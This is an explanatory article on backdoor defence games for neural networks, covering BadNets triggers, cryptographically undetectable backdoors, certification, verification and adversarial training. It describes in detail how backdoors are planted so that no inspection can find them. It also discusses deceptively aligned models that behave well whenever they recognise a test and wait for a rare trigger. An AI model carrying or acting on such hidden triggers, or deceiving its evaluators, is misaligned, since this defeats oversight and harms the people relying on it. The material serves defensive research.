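# Backdoor defence games: how a defender can certify a neural network against hidden catastrophic inputs

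## What a backdoor is and what makes up a defence game

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that alters the model's behaviour on certain inputs and leaves it nearly unchanged on ordinary ones. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the altered behaviour. Backdoors matter because many people pay a company to train their model, or download a finished model and adapt it, which gives someone else the chance to tamper with it. A backdoor defence game describes this situation mathematically as a game between an attacker, who may tamper with a model, and a defender, who must keep the tampering from doing harm. The aim of the theory is to determine under which rules the defender can be sure of winning.

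### A classifier that passes its test

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give an early example in *BadNets*, using a network that takes a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels, and outputs a label from 0 to 9. An honestly trained network labelled 99.5% of the images correctly. They then trained networks of the same design to also label one chosen digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5, whenever a single bright pixel appeared in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. They tried all 90 pairs of digits. On clean images, the error rate of the tampered networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained one, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the tampered networks failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

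In a variant of the attack, the pixel made the network read every digit as one higher. That network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, so a user choosing between them by test score would have picked the backdoored one.

The backdoor acts like a second network that only detects the pixel and, when the pixel is present, overrides the output of the network that classifies digits. The attacker in this case could not add a second network because the user had fixed the design, but the weights of a single ordinary network were enough for both jobs.

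Some notation will serve for everything that follows. The original function f is the model before the attacker's change, and the backdoored function f* is the model after it. The input distribution D is the probability distribution from which ordinary inputs come. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, require two things of a backdoor with trigger x*:

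P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn at random from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The number ε (epsilon) is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions may differ. For the network that moved every digit up by one, ε = 0.01 is large enough, because at least one of the two networks is wrong wherever they disagree, and their error rates add up to just under 1%.

In this notation the trigger is one particular input, but much of the experimental literature uses the word for a pattern, such as the bright pixel or a sticker on a road sign. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines it that way and uses the pattern to distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An adversarial alteration is made for one image and generally fails on others, whereas the same backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. An adversarial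 attack can also succeed on a model nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor requires someone to change the model.

### Why a good test score says little

Suppose that f and f* differ on one ordinary input in a million, and that the user tests the model on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from D. The chance that the functions agree on all of them is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. The user would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one where the functions differ, and might still not notice it. An honest digit reader with an error rate of 0.5% makes about 50 mistakes on 10,000 images, so one more would not stand out. The corner-pixel trigger is even harder to detect, because a clean test set of any size will never contain it.

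An input that is rare under D can still do a lot of damage if an attacker chooses the inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds its accuracy acceptable. However, the company has kept a way to change a few low-order digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan, and it sells this service to applicants. Triggers are rare in the bank's test set, but the company's customers can submit them as often as they like. Test accuracy is an average over D, so it carries over to deployment only as long as the inputs there also come from D.

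### Why the problem is put as a game

Testing a defence on known attacks does not establish how well it will work against an attacker who has read about it. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that without formal definitions, this way of studying defences leads to "cat-and-mouse games", in which research groups answer each other with ever newer attacks and detectors. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for an unusually small change that sends inputs of every class to the same label, since a small trigger that works on every class would produce this effect. Wang and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might evade the method by confining the trigger to certain classes of input, and they had to extend it to cover that case.

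A game replaces the list of known attacks with the words "for every attack". The attacker in it is a convenient way of speaking; Christiano and colleagues call theirs "shorthand for a universal quantifier". To say that the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ means:

there is a defence such that, for every attack the rules allow, the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The defender must show that a single defence works against every attack the game allows. The defence is fixed first, so the attacker can study it and choose the attack it handles worst. The claim that every attack has some defence is much weaker, and is close to what past successes support, since somebody can usually design a defence against an attack once it is public. A proof of the stronger claim gives the defender a certificate, which is a guarantee, under stated assumptions, against every attack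 in the game. The certificate does not cover attacks outside the game, so the rules deserve as much attention as the theorems.

A defender can catch every attack by calling every model backdoored, so the game must sometimes present a clean model and count a false alarm as a loss. If clean and backdoored cases are equally common, a defender can still win half the time by tossing a coin, so a win probability of 1/2 doesn't show that the defender can detect backdoors.

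### The choices that fix a game

Much of the apparent disagreement between results in this field arises because they concern different games. These games differ mainly in five choices.

A defence game must specify who picks the trigger and when. In the digit example, the attacker picked it and could have picked anything. Christiano and colleagues instead draw the trigger at random from D, because an attacker who can choose it freely can hide a backdoor too easily. The timing matters because an attacker who knows the trigger before choosing the original function can make that function the peculiar one and let the "backdoored" function look normal.

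A game also limits how far the attacker may change the model. The bound ε limits the change in behaviour. A game may also limit the model's form, by requiring f and f* to belong to the same class of functions, such as all networks of a given design. Or it may limit the attacker's means. Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to set the weights by hand, while other games allow changes only to the training data, or only to the random numbers used in training. A small ε makes ordinary testing useless, but it also restricts the attacker, who has fewer functions to choose from.

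A defence game also specifies what each player knows. A defender with white-box access sees the model's full description, which for a neural network means its architecture and all its weights. With black-box access, the defender sees only the model's outputs on inputs the defender chooses. Much of the security literature uses these terms for what the attacker sees, but here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues, they refer to the defender. White-box access is stronger because anyone who has the description can also run the model, though having the weights is not enough to understand them. The defender may also have some correctly labelled examples or a record of the training. The attacker normally knows the defence, because of the order of the clauses above, but need not know everything. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, for example, he never sees the images that the user has kept back for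 testing.

The rules of a game also set how much computation each side may use. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A defender with unlimited computation could run the model on all of them, but no real defender could. Some theorems assume unlimited computation in order to establish whether the information needed for a defence exists at all. Others limit the defender to the number of steps a realistic computer could take.

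The last choice is what the defender must output, and the tasks on offer differ greatly in difficulty:

- In static detection the defender decides whether a model has a backdoor without being given a suspect input.
- In runtime detection the defender receives a particular input along with the model and decides whether that input is a trigger.
- Identification, which Wang and colleagues list as a separate goal, means reconstructing the trigger itself.
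- Mitigation means obtaining correct outputs, or a clean model, without deciding whether there was a backdoor.
- In the last task the defender bounds the probability that the model ever produces a catastrophic output, whatever the cause.

A result about one of these tasks may not carry over to another. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that defeat static detection, and Christiano and colleagues cite this as their reason for studying runtime detection. The attacker also doesn't have to be a person. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can later act on other aims.

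### Terms from learning theory

A defender who could learn the original function from examples could compare it with the model on the suspect input, so learning theory comes up often. In learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how rich a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

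Threshold functions on the number line output 1 for every x at or above some cut-off t and 0 below it. Sorrell (2026) shows in *VC Dimension and PAC Learnability* that they shatter any single point, since t can be placed on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot give 1 to the outer two of three points and 0 to the middle one. Neural networks have a far larger VC dimension. Sorrell gives an upper bound of order W·L·log W for networks with W weights and L layers that are built from ReLUs, a common type of unit.

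PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts that paper among the works that founded the study of learning as a problem for efficient algorithms. The learner receives random inputs from D, each with its correct label f(x), and must output a function h. Let α be the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. A class is PAC learnable if a single algorithm works for every f in the class, every D and every α and δ, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs an h that differs from f on at most a share α of inputs. The algorithm may use more examples as α and δ shrink. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

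For example, a learner trying to find a threshold can output any cut-off that fits the examples. Its error rate can exceed α only if no example fell in the interval of probability α just below the true cut-off, or none fell in the matching interval just above it. With m examples, the chance of either is at most 2(1 − α)^m, which is below δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/α. *Lecture 5*, a set of University of Delaware notes, gives the same figure. For 1% error and 95% confidence, 369 examples are enough.

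An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length n. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes after 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A PAC learning algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/δ.

### Terms from cryptography

Attackers who want to hide something use ideas from cryptography, which defines hiding precisely. An algorithm receives a sample from one of two distributions and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering 1 on the first distribution and on the second. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible but 1/n^10 is not. Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if every algorithm, however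 slow, has negligible advantage. They are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time algorithm has negligible advantage, even if it can use random numbers.

A pseudorandom generator shows how the two notions differ. It stretches a random string of n bits, the seed, into 2n bits that look random. It can output at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings, so an observer with unlimited computation can try every seed and almost always tell the output from a truly random string. If the generator is secure, no polynomial-time observer can do noticeably better than guessing.

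A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that yields that output, except with negligible probability. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, which computers can do almost instantly, while nobody has published a fast method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

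A digital signature scheme provides a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A phone, for example, checks a signature before it installs a software update. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even when given signatures on many other messages of its choice. Goldwasser and colleagues note that one-way functions suffice to build signature schemes. Properly signed messages make very good backdoor triggers because they are easy to recognise and practically impossible to produce by accident.

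Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of efficiently scrambling a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of equal size behave identically, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. For example, the formulas "x and y" and "not (not-x or not-y)" agree on every input, so after padding to equal length and obfuscation, nobody could efficiently work out which one the programmer had written. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai that rests on well-studied hardness assumptions. The indistinguishability guarantee doesn't cover programs that differ on even a single input, as an original function and its backdoored version always do.

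## Certifying that no input is catastrophic

The strongest guarantee a defender could ask for is that the model never does anything catastrophic, whatever input it receives. Write M for the model and M(x) for its output on input x. A catastrophe detector C is a procedure that marks an output as catastrophic (C = 1) or not (C = 0). The guarantee is then:

for every input x, C(M(x)) = 0.

This statement doesn't involve an original function, ε or an input distribution. If it is true, it rules out catastrophic inputs regardless of who picked the trigger or when, including any that arose by accident in training. But it covers only what C classifies as catastrophic, so the network could still contain the loan company's backdoor.

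### What the detector must get right

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment), calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth meets this definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not, although it is undesirable. The paper's example is an AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions, and that must never suggest building a doomsday device.

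The Center asks two things of the detector C. It should have a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe among the model M's outputs, which rules out a detector that never fires. It must also be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C, which rules out a detector that always fires. M has to be useful because a model that refuses every request would easily avoid triggering C.

The all-inputs guarantee needs stricter versions of both conditions. For comparing models, C only needs a reasonable chance of catching a catastrophe, because a dangerous model will still set it off more often than a harmless one. For a guarantee, C must recognise every catastrophic output M can produce, since an attacker would aim for the kind it misses. C must also never raise a false alarm on a good model's output, because a single false alarm among all possible inputs makes the statement false.

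The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody knows how to build even the weaker version. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine M's suggestions. The weaker system would get more time than M had, could question M about each part of a plan and run its own experiments, and would flag whatever it did not understand. However, a much more capable M might design a harmful action that the weaker system has no chance of recognising. Some harmless outputs might also trigger an alarm, in the way that adversarial examples fool image classifiers. Flagging everything unfamiliar makes the system less likely to miss harmful actions but more likely to raise false alarms.

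If C were perfect and fast, the defender could skip the certificate, run C on every output and block the bad ones. The Center assumes that C would be too slow for this once the model is in use, and adds that blocking an output can itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback. In the case considered here, the defender therefore has a satisfactory but slow C and must establish the guarantee before releasing the model.

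### What clean test runs establish

The simplest method is to run the model on many inputs and check the outputs. Let p be the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D, and suppose that N independent draws produce no catastrophe. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The defender can reject every value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

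(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true p is, a defender who follows this rule will announce too low a bound at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular model is safe with probability 95%.

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 0.0003. If users then send the model a billion queries from the same distribution, a rate of 0.0003 would mean 300,000 catastrophes. The tests give no reason to expect that many, but they can't rule it out. The defender needs three billion clean runs to lower the bound to one expected catastrophe in the billion queries. Lowering the chance of even one catastrophe to 5% takes about 58 billion clean runs, or 58 for every later query.

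The same imbalance between testing and use matters for deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI system typically spends more time in use than in training, so a system that misbehaves at a low, constant rate can escape notice in training and still eventually cause a catastrophe.

The bound also assumes that later inputs come from D and that the model hasn't changed since the test. If the defender finds a failure and the developer retrains the model, the count restarts at zero. The bound stays above zero for any finite N, so sampling cannot guarantee that no input is catastrophic unless the defender can run every possible input.

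### Proving the guarantee from the weights

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It tries to prove that no input in the set produces a forbidden output, or to find a counterexample. Its proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so in principle a verifier can rule out forbidden outputs across the whole set, which sampling cannot do. To get the all-inputs guarantee, the defender would write C as a neural network too, attach it to the end of M, and use the verifier to check whether the combined network can ever output 1.

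Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which here means running the network on a proposed counterexample. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

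The usual way to prove such a result is to translate a problem that is already known to be NP-complete into the new one. In the problem 3-SAT, the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause of a formula true, where a clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems that turn 3-SAT formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The following construction has exactly that size:

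- For the clause "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃", the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false.
- The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause units. With every input at 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if all the clauses are true.
- Fractional inputs could cheat, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these terms.

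An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

The result concerns the worst case, and verifiers do much better on many real networks. A verifier computes bounds on each layer's output and, where the bounds are too loose, it divides the problem into cases. For example, it might have to prove that the small function from the construction, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), never exceeds 0.6 for x between 0 and 1. Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the crude upper bound on the difference is 1, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 1/2. Below that point, the second unit outputs 0 and the function equals x. Above it, both units are active and the function equals 1 − x. The maximum is 1/2 in both cases, which completes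 the proof. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, patterns of active and inactive units, so the verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most cases together.

In the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best ones have converged on this combination of bounds and case splits. The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems on the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026, when Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, listed 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The networks and properties vary widely:

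| Problem set | Parameters | Numbers in the input | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition for a controller holds in every state within fixed limits |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A sentence classifier gives the right answer throughout a box around a sentence's variants |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Aircraft collision warnings obey a rule over a range of flight situations |
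| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | An image keeps its label under changes to one, several or all pixels |

Verification has improved on fixed problems. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. But properties that cover every permitted input, as in cersyve, are unusual, and those networks are tiny. For large networks, the property usually covers only inputs close to one image. Such a guarantee does not rule out a backdoor. The corner-pixel trigger changes a pixel from dark to bright, which is far more than the 1/255 change that the ViT proofs cover. A defender could let that pixel take any value in the proof, but would first have to guess where the trigger was.

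The proofs for the sentence problems also fall short of the all-inputs guarantee because they cover only part of the system. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that receives them. A proof for the engineering assistant would have to cover a whole modern AI system and a detector that may do more computation than the system itself.

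Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2025 the organisers scored the results twice, first accepting only exact counterexamples and then allowing an error of one millionth. SobolBox relies on sampling and optimisation, and 382 of its "no violation" answers changed from correct to incorrect under the second rule. The same happened to 18 proofs from CORA, which computes enclosures of all possible outputs, and to none from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is one cause of such disputes. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified which software decides such cases, but they concede that no rule independent of the implementation can settle the closest ones. Rounding seldom changes how a network without a backdoor behaves, but an attacker who sets the weights could make a backdoor depend on it.

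### Adversarial training as a repeated game

When developers cannot prove that a model has no catastrophic inputs, they can search for failures and train the model to avoid them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, propose this for settings where a single action can be catastrophic, so that good average performance is not enough. In each round of the game, a red team, which may consist of people, programs or other models, searches for an input x with C(M(x)) = 1. The trainer then adjusts M until the inputs found so far are no longer catastrophic, and the red team searches again on the new model. The game ends when the red team fails to find such an input.

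If a red team were certain to find a catastrophic input whenever one existed, its failure to find one would prove that there are none. A real red team has a limited budget, so its failure shows only that it found nothing with that much effort. In the 2022 experiments, adversarial training about doubled the effort needed to find another failing input. This helps, but an attacker willing to put in twice the effort could still find one.

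Users may try things that the red team never thought of. They may also search deliberately for catastrophic inputs, with more resources than the developer had. The Alignment Research Center points out that people often get around the safeguards of new AI systems shortly after release, despite the developers' efforts. Part of the trouble is that the red team moves before release and the attacker moves afterwards, against a model that no longer changes in response.

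A model that can recognise a test poses a different problem, because more red-teaming may not help. The trainer can correct only the misbehaviour that the red team provokes, so a model that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test leaves nothing to correct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes how a model could learn what the training process rewards and start to appear aligned before training has actually given it that aim. Further rounds might then even make the model better at telling a test from real use.

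### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano, who co-wrote the definition of a backdoor above, gives an example in which the red team fails even though it understands the model completely. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as a challenge to factor it. The model misbehaves only if its input contains one of the two factors. The model can check this with a single division, but to trigger the misbehaviour the red team would have to factor RSA-2048, which we assume nobody can do while the model is in training.

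If a model behaves catastrophically when given the factors of RSA-2048, a catastrophic input certainly exists. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so the defender can disprove the guarantee that no input is catastrophic and still be unable to produce a counterexample. If RSA-2048 is replaced in the model's program with a prime of the same length, no input can trigger the behaviour, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. The guarantee then holds if the model is otherwise sound. A red team that only tries inputs would find nothing in either model.

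Nobody can find the factors with today's computers, but that may change. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a preprint from a Sydney-based group estimating that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits (the basic hardware units of a quantum computer), about a tenth of the previous estimate. He finds the claim plausible but has not verified the details. A model that passed adversarial training before such a machine existed could fail once one was running.

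The probability of drawing a catastrophic input is a separate matter, and depends on the distribution. Suppose D produces random strings of 1,024 binary digits and each factor has that length. The chance of drawing one of the two factors is then 2/2^1024, or about 1 in 10^308, so sampling from D would practically never find one. Once somebody publishes the factors, however, any user can type them in. As with the corner pixel, the defender is protected only while such an input is hard to find, however rare it is under D.

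### Letting the red team describe an input

The red team in this example knows exactly what is wrong with the model and fails only because the rules require an actual input. Relaxed adversarial training lets the red team submit a description of inputs, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a specific input.

With descriptions, a round might go as follows. The red team submits a condition A, such as "the input contains a factor of RSA-2048". An evaluator then estimates two numbers: the probability that an input satisfying A ever arrives while the model is in use, and the probability that M behaves catastrophically if one does. The trainer penalises M by their product,

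P(A) × P(catastrophe | A).

For Christiano's model the second number is 1, and the evaluator can work this out from the program without knowing the factors. The first number is a judgement about the future of computing, but it is far larger than 10^−308, so the trainer gets a signal to remove the misbehaviour years before anybody can trigger it. For the model with the prime, the first number is 0 and there is no penalty. The formula needs the first number because the red team could otherwise get a good model penalised by describing impossible situations. This number can also be hard to determine. For example, cryptographers strongly suspect that some input makes SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, output all zeros, but nobody has proved it.

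The version with distributions needs less interpretation. The Alignment Research Center observes that any procedure a red team uses to generate inputs defines a distribution. Suppose the procedure yields a catastrophic input once in a trillion attempts. A million attempts will almost certainly find none, and ordinary adversarial training will stop there. If the defender could estimate that one-in-a-trillion chance directly from the weights, the trainer could reduce it further while the red team looked for distributions that raised it. The estimate could also expose a model that recognises tests, because such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use and so have a higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless model.

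Letting the red team propose distributions of inputs does not solve the RSA-2048 case. Any distribution it can write down without knowing the factors gives those factors a probability near 10^−308, which is too small for the trainer to act on. The Center accepts that a deceptive model could wait for such an input, for instance the solution to a puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. The Center hopes to address this by understanding future inputs as well as the model does, but how to do that is still an open problem.

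Descriptions avoid that difficulty, but the evaluator must then find the check inside the model and work out what would happen if it succeeded. This is easy when the model is a short program that contains the number RSA-2048. In a large network, the same check may be spread over many weights, and an attacker can use cryptography to hide it from every efficient inspection.

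## Detecting a backdoor by inspecting the model

Goldwasser and colleagues define static detection, the task of judging a model without a suspect input, as a game with two training procedures. Train is the honest procedure the client asked for, and Backdoor is the attacker's, which also outputs a secret key. A referee tosses a coin to choose a procedure, runs it on data from D and gives the resulting model to the defender, who must say which procedure produced it. A defender with advantage *a* in telling the two apart wins with probability 1/2 + *a*/2.

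The attacker uses the key in a third procedure, Activate, which takes any input x and returns an input x′ within a small distance γ of x that the backdoored model gives the opposite label. The attacker can therefore turn any loan application into a trigger by changing it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D, every polynomial-time defender has negligible advantage. It is black-box undetectable if this holds when defenders can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even when they can see all the weights.

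The honest model in this game is a random output of Train, so the backdoored model only has to look like a typical one. For example, it must be about as accurate, or the defender could win by measuring accuracy. The choice of Train therefore matters, and much of the disagreement about later constructions is about which honest models to compare against.

A claim that a backdoor is undetectable is based either on experiments in which particular detectors, such as Neural Cleanse, failed on particular models, or on a proof that covers every polynomial-time detector. Such a proof depends on a hardness assumption and describes what happens as models grow, so it may guarantee little for a model of a given size.

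### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple construction for black-and-white images whose pixels are divided into 100 groups. The attacker picks a secret pattern of 100 bits, each specifying whether one group should have an odd or even number of white pixels, and adds a circuit that checks the image against the pattern. If every group matches, the circuit overrides the original network and outputs the label indicated by one chosen pixel. An image picked without knowledge of the pattern passes with probability 2^−100, so a defender who makes a billion queries has about a 1 in 10^21 chance of seeing the override. The attacker can make any image pass and set its label by changing at most one pixel per group, plus the chosen pixel.

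Anyone who reads this network can find the circuit, and anyone who knows the groups can work out the pattern from a single backdoored image. Digital signatures prevent outsiders from reusing the backdoor in this way. The attacker treats the input as a content part w, a single bit y and a string σ, and builds the model

f*(w, y, σ) = the label that y encodes, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

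The model contains the public verification key, while the attacker keeps the signing key. With signatures of 512 bits, a common length, Activate changes at most 513 bits of the input. A colour image of 150,000 numbers can hold that many changes in its lowest-order digits, where nobody would see them.

The clean and backdoored models answer a query differently only if the query contains a valid signature. A defender who could tell them apart by querying them would therefore have forged a signature. This proves black-box undetectability for every training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

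The weights contain only the public key, so seeing them does not help anyone find a trigger. As with the RSA-2048 model, the defender knows that triggers exist but cannot produce one. The defender can still win the static game with white-box access, because honest models do not contain a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the check, but they show that it adds little depth. With suitable signature schemes, adding it to a network of depth d produces a network of depth max(d, 4).

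The backdoor is also provably non-replicable, meaning that outsiders cannot learn to use it from examples. In the definition, an outsider has the whole model and can buy backdoored versions of as many loan applications as they like. The outsider tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. The second input must not be one of the purchases, since otherwise the outsider could succeed by pairing a purchased input with a slightly altered copy. Many models have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find, so the definition compares this outsider with one who has the model but no purchases. The backdoor is non-replicable if the purchases improve the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

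The proof shows that an outsider who has bought no backdoored examples can simulate buying them. The outsider generates a new pair of signature keys, puts the verification key into the model, and uses the signing key to make backdoored examples for the buyer's strategy. If that strategy produces a new pair of inputs, the pair cannot depend on a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. It must be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on the original model.

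### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

To get past a defender with white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler type of network, known as random Fourier features. The classifier has one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Here gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries of gᵢ and x. The honest procedure draws every entry of each vector gᵢ from the standard normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then keeps these numbers fixed and trains only the output weights wᵢ.

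The attacker changes only how the vectors gᵢ are drawn. A secret vector s serves as the key, and the attacker draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but makes gᵢ·s almost exactly a half-integer, such as −0.5, 1.5 or 3.5. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding s to the input.

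Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, so the hidden unit outputs cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If gᵢ·s = 3.5, adding s to x changes 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. In general, adding a half-integer shifts the angle by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of the cosine. Every hidden unit changes sign, so the sum does too, and the label flips. Because the products gᵢ·s are only approximately half-integers, the theorem assumes that the classifier's sum is never extremely close to zero on valid inputs.

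The proof that no efficient defender can detect this is a reduction. If some defender could, anyone holding vectors of unknown origin could run the rest of the training procedure on them, show the defender the resulting model, and learn from the answer whether the vectors came from the normal distribution or from the pancakes. But Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that telling the two apart is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the hardness of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

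The reduction works for any data and any efficient method of training the output weights that meets the assumption about the sum. It also holds if the defender sees the training data and the random numbers. A client who required the provider to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would still receive a backdoored model unless the proof also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. This changes the rules of the game, because the attacker no longer controls the randomness. Their approach helps when the provider only contributes computing power, but is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the provider's expertise.

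Anyone who has a backdoored input and its original can copy this backdoor, because the difference between the two is the key s. Making the trigger smaller can also make it less secure. For an input of d = 1,000,000 numbers, the attacker could use a key with 100 nonzero entries and a length of 20, but the security would then depend on a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions, which is easier than one in a million dimensions.

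### Why this obstructs certificates of robustness

Suppose a training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and that without the backdoor it always produces robust classifiers, meaning no input has an adversarial example within distance γ. Then every input to a backdoored model has an adversarial example within γ, yet no efficient defender can tell the backdoored models from the robust ones.

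An efficient certifier that never approves a model with such adversarial examples approves none of the backdoored models. Its approval rate on honest models can be only negligibly higher, because otherwise it would distinguish the two. It therefore refuses practically all of the honest models, although every one of them is robust. Similarly, a certifier that wrongly approves 1% of the backdoored models can approve only about 1% of the honest ones.

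The verifiers that compute bounds and split cases do not contradict this argument, because their running time can grow exponentially. They could prove some of these honest models robust, but the argument implies they would take too long on almost all of them.

The result's scope depends on what the certifier can inspect. If it can only query the model, signatures can be used to build a suitable backdoor for every training procedure, including any robust one invented in the future. If it can see the weights, the result requires a robust training procedure with a white-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point to evidence that networks with random features resist adversarial examples. They also note that naturally occurring adversarial examples typically require a change of size about √d, which is 1,000 when d is a million, whereas the key above requires a change of only 20.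 This suggests, but does not prove, that random-feature models might be robust to changes of the smaller size.

### Hiding a backdoor with obfuscation

The random-feature proof needs an honest model that contains fresh random numbers. Obfuscation offers a way to cover more general networks. The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation does not cover f and f* directly, because they behave differently, but a standard argument in cryptography gets around this with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits to 2n:

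1. Add to f a check that overrides the output if G, applied to part of the input, equals a fixed string t of 2n bits. If t is truly random, then with probability at least 1 − 2^−n no input passes the check. The program behaves exactly like f, so after obfuscation nobody can efficiently tell the two apart.
2. Replace t with G(s) for a secret seed s. The generator is secure, so no efficient algorithm notices the change. But now anyone who knows s can pass the check.

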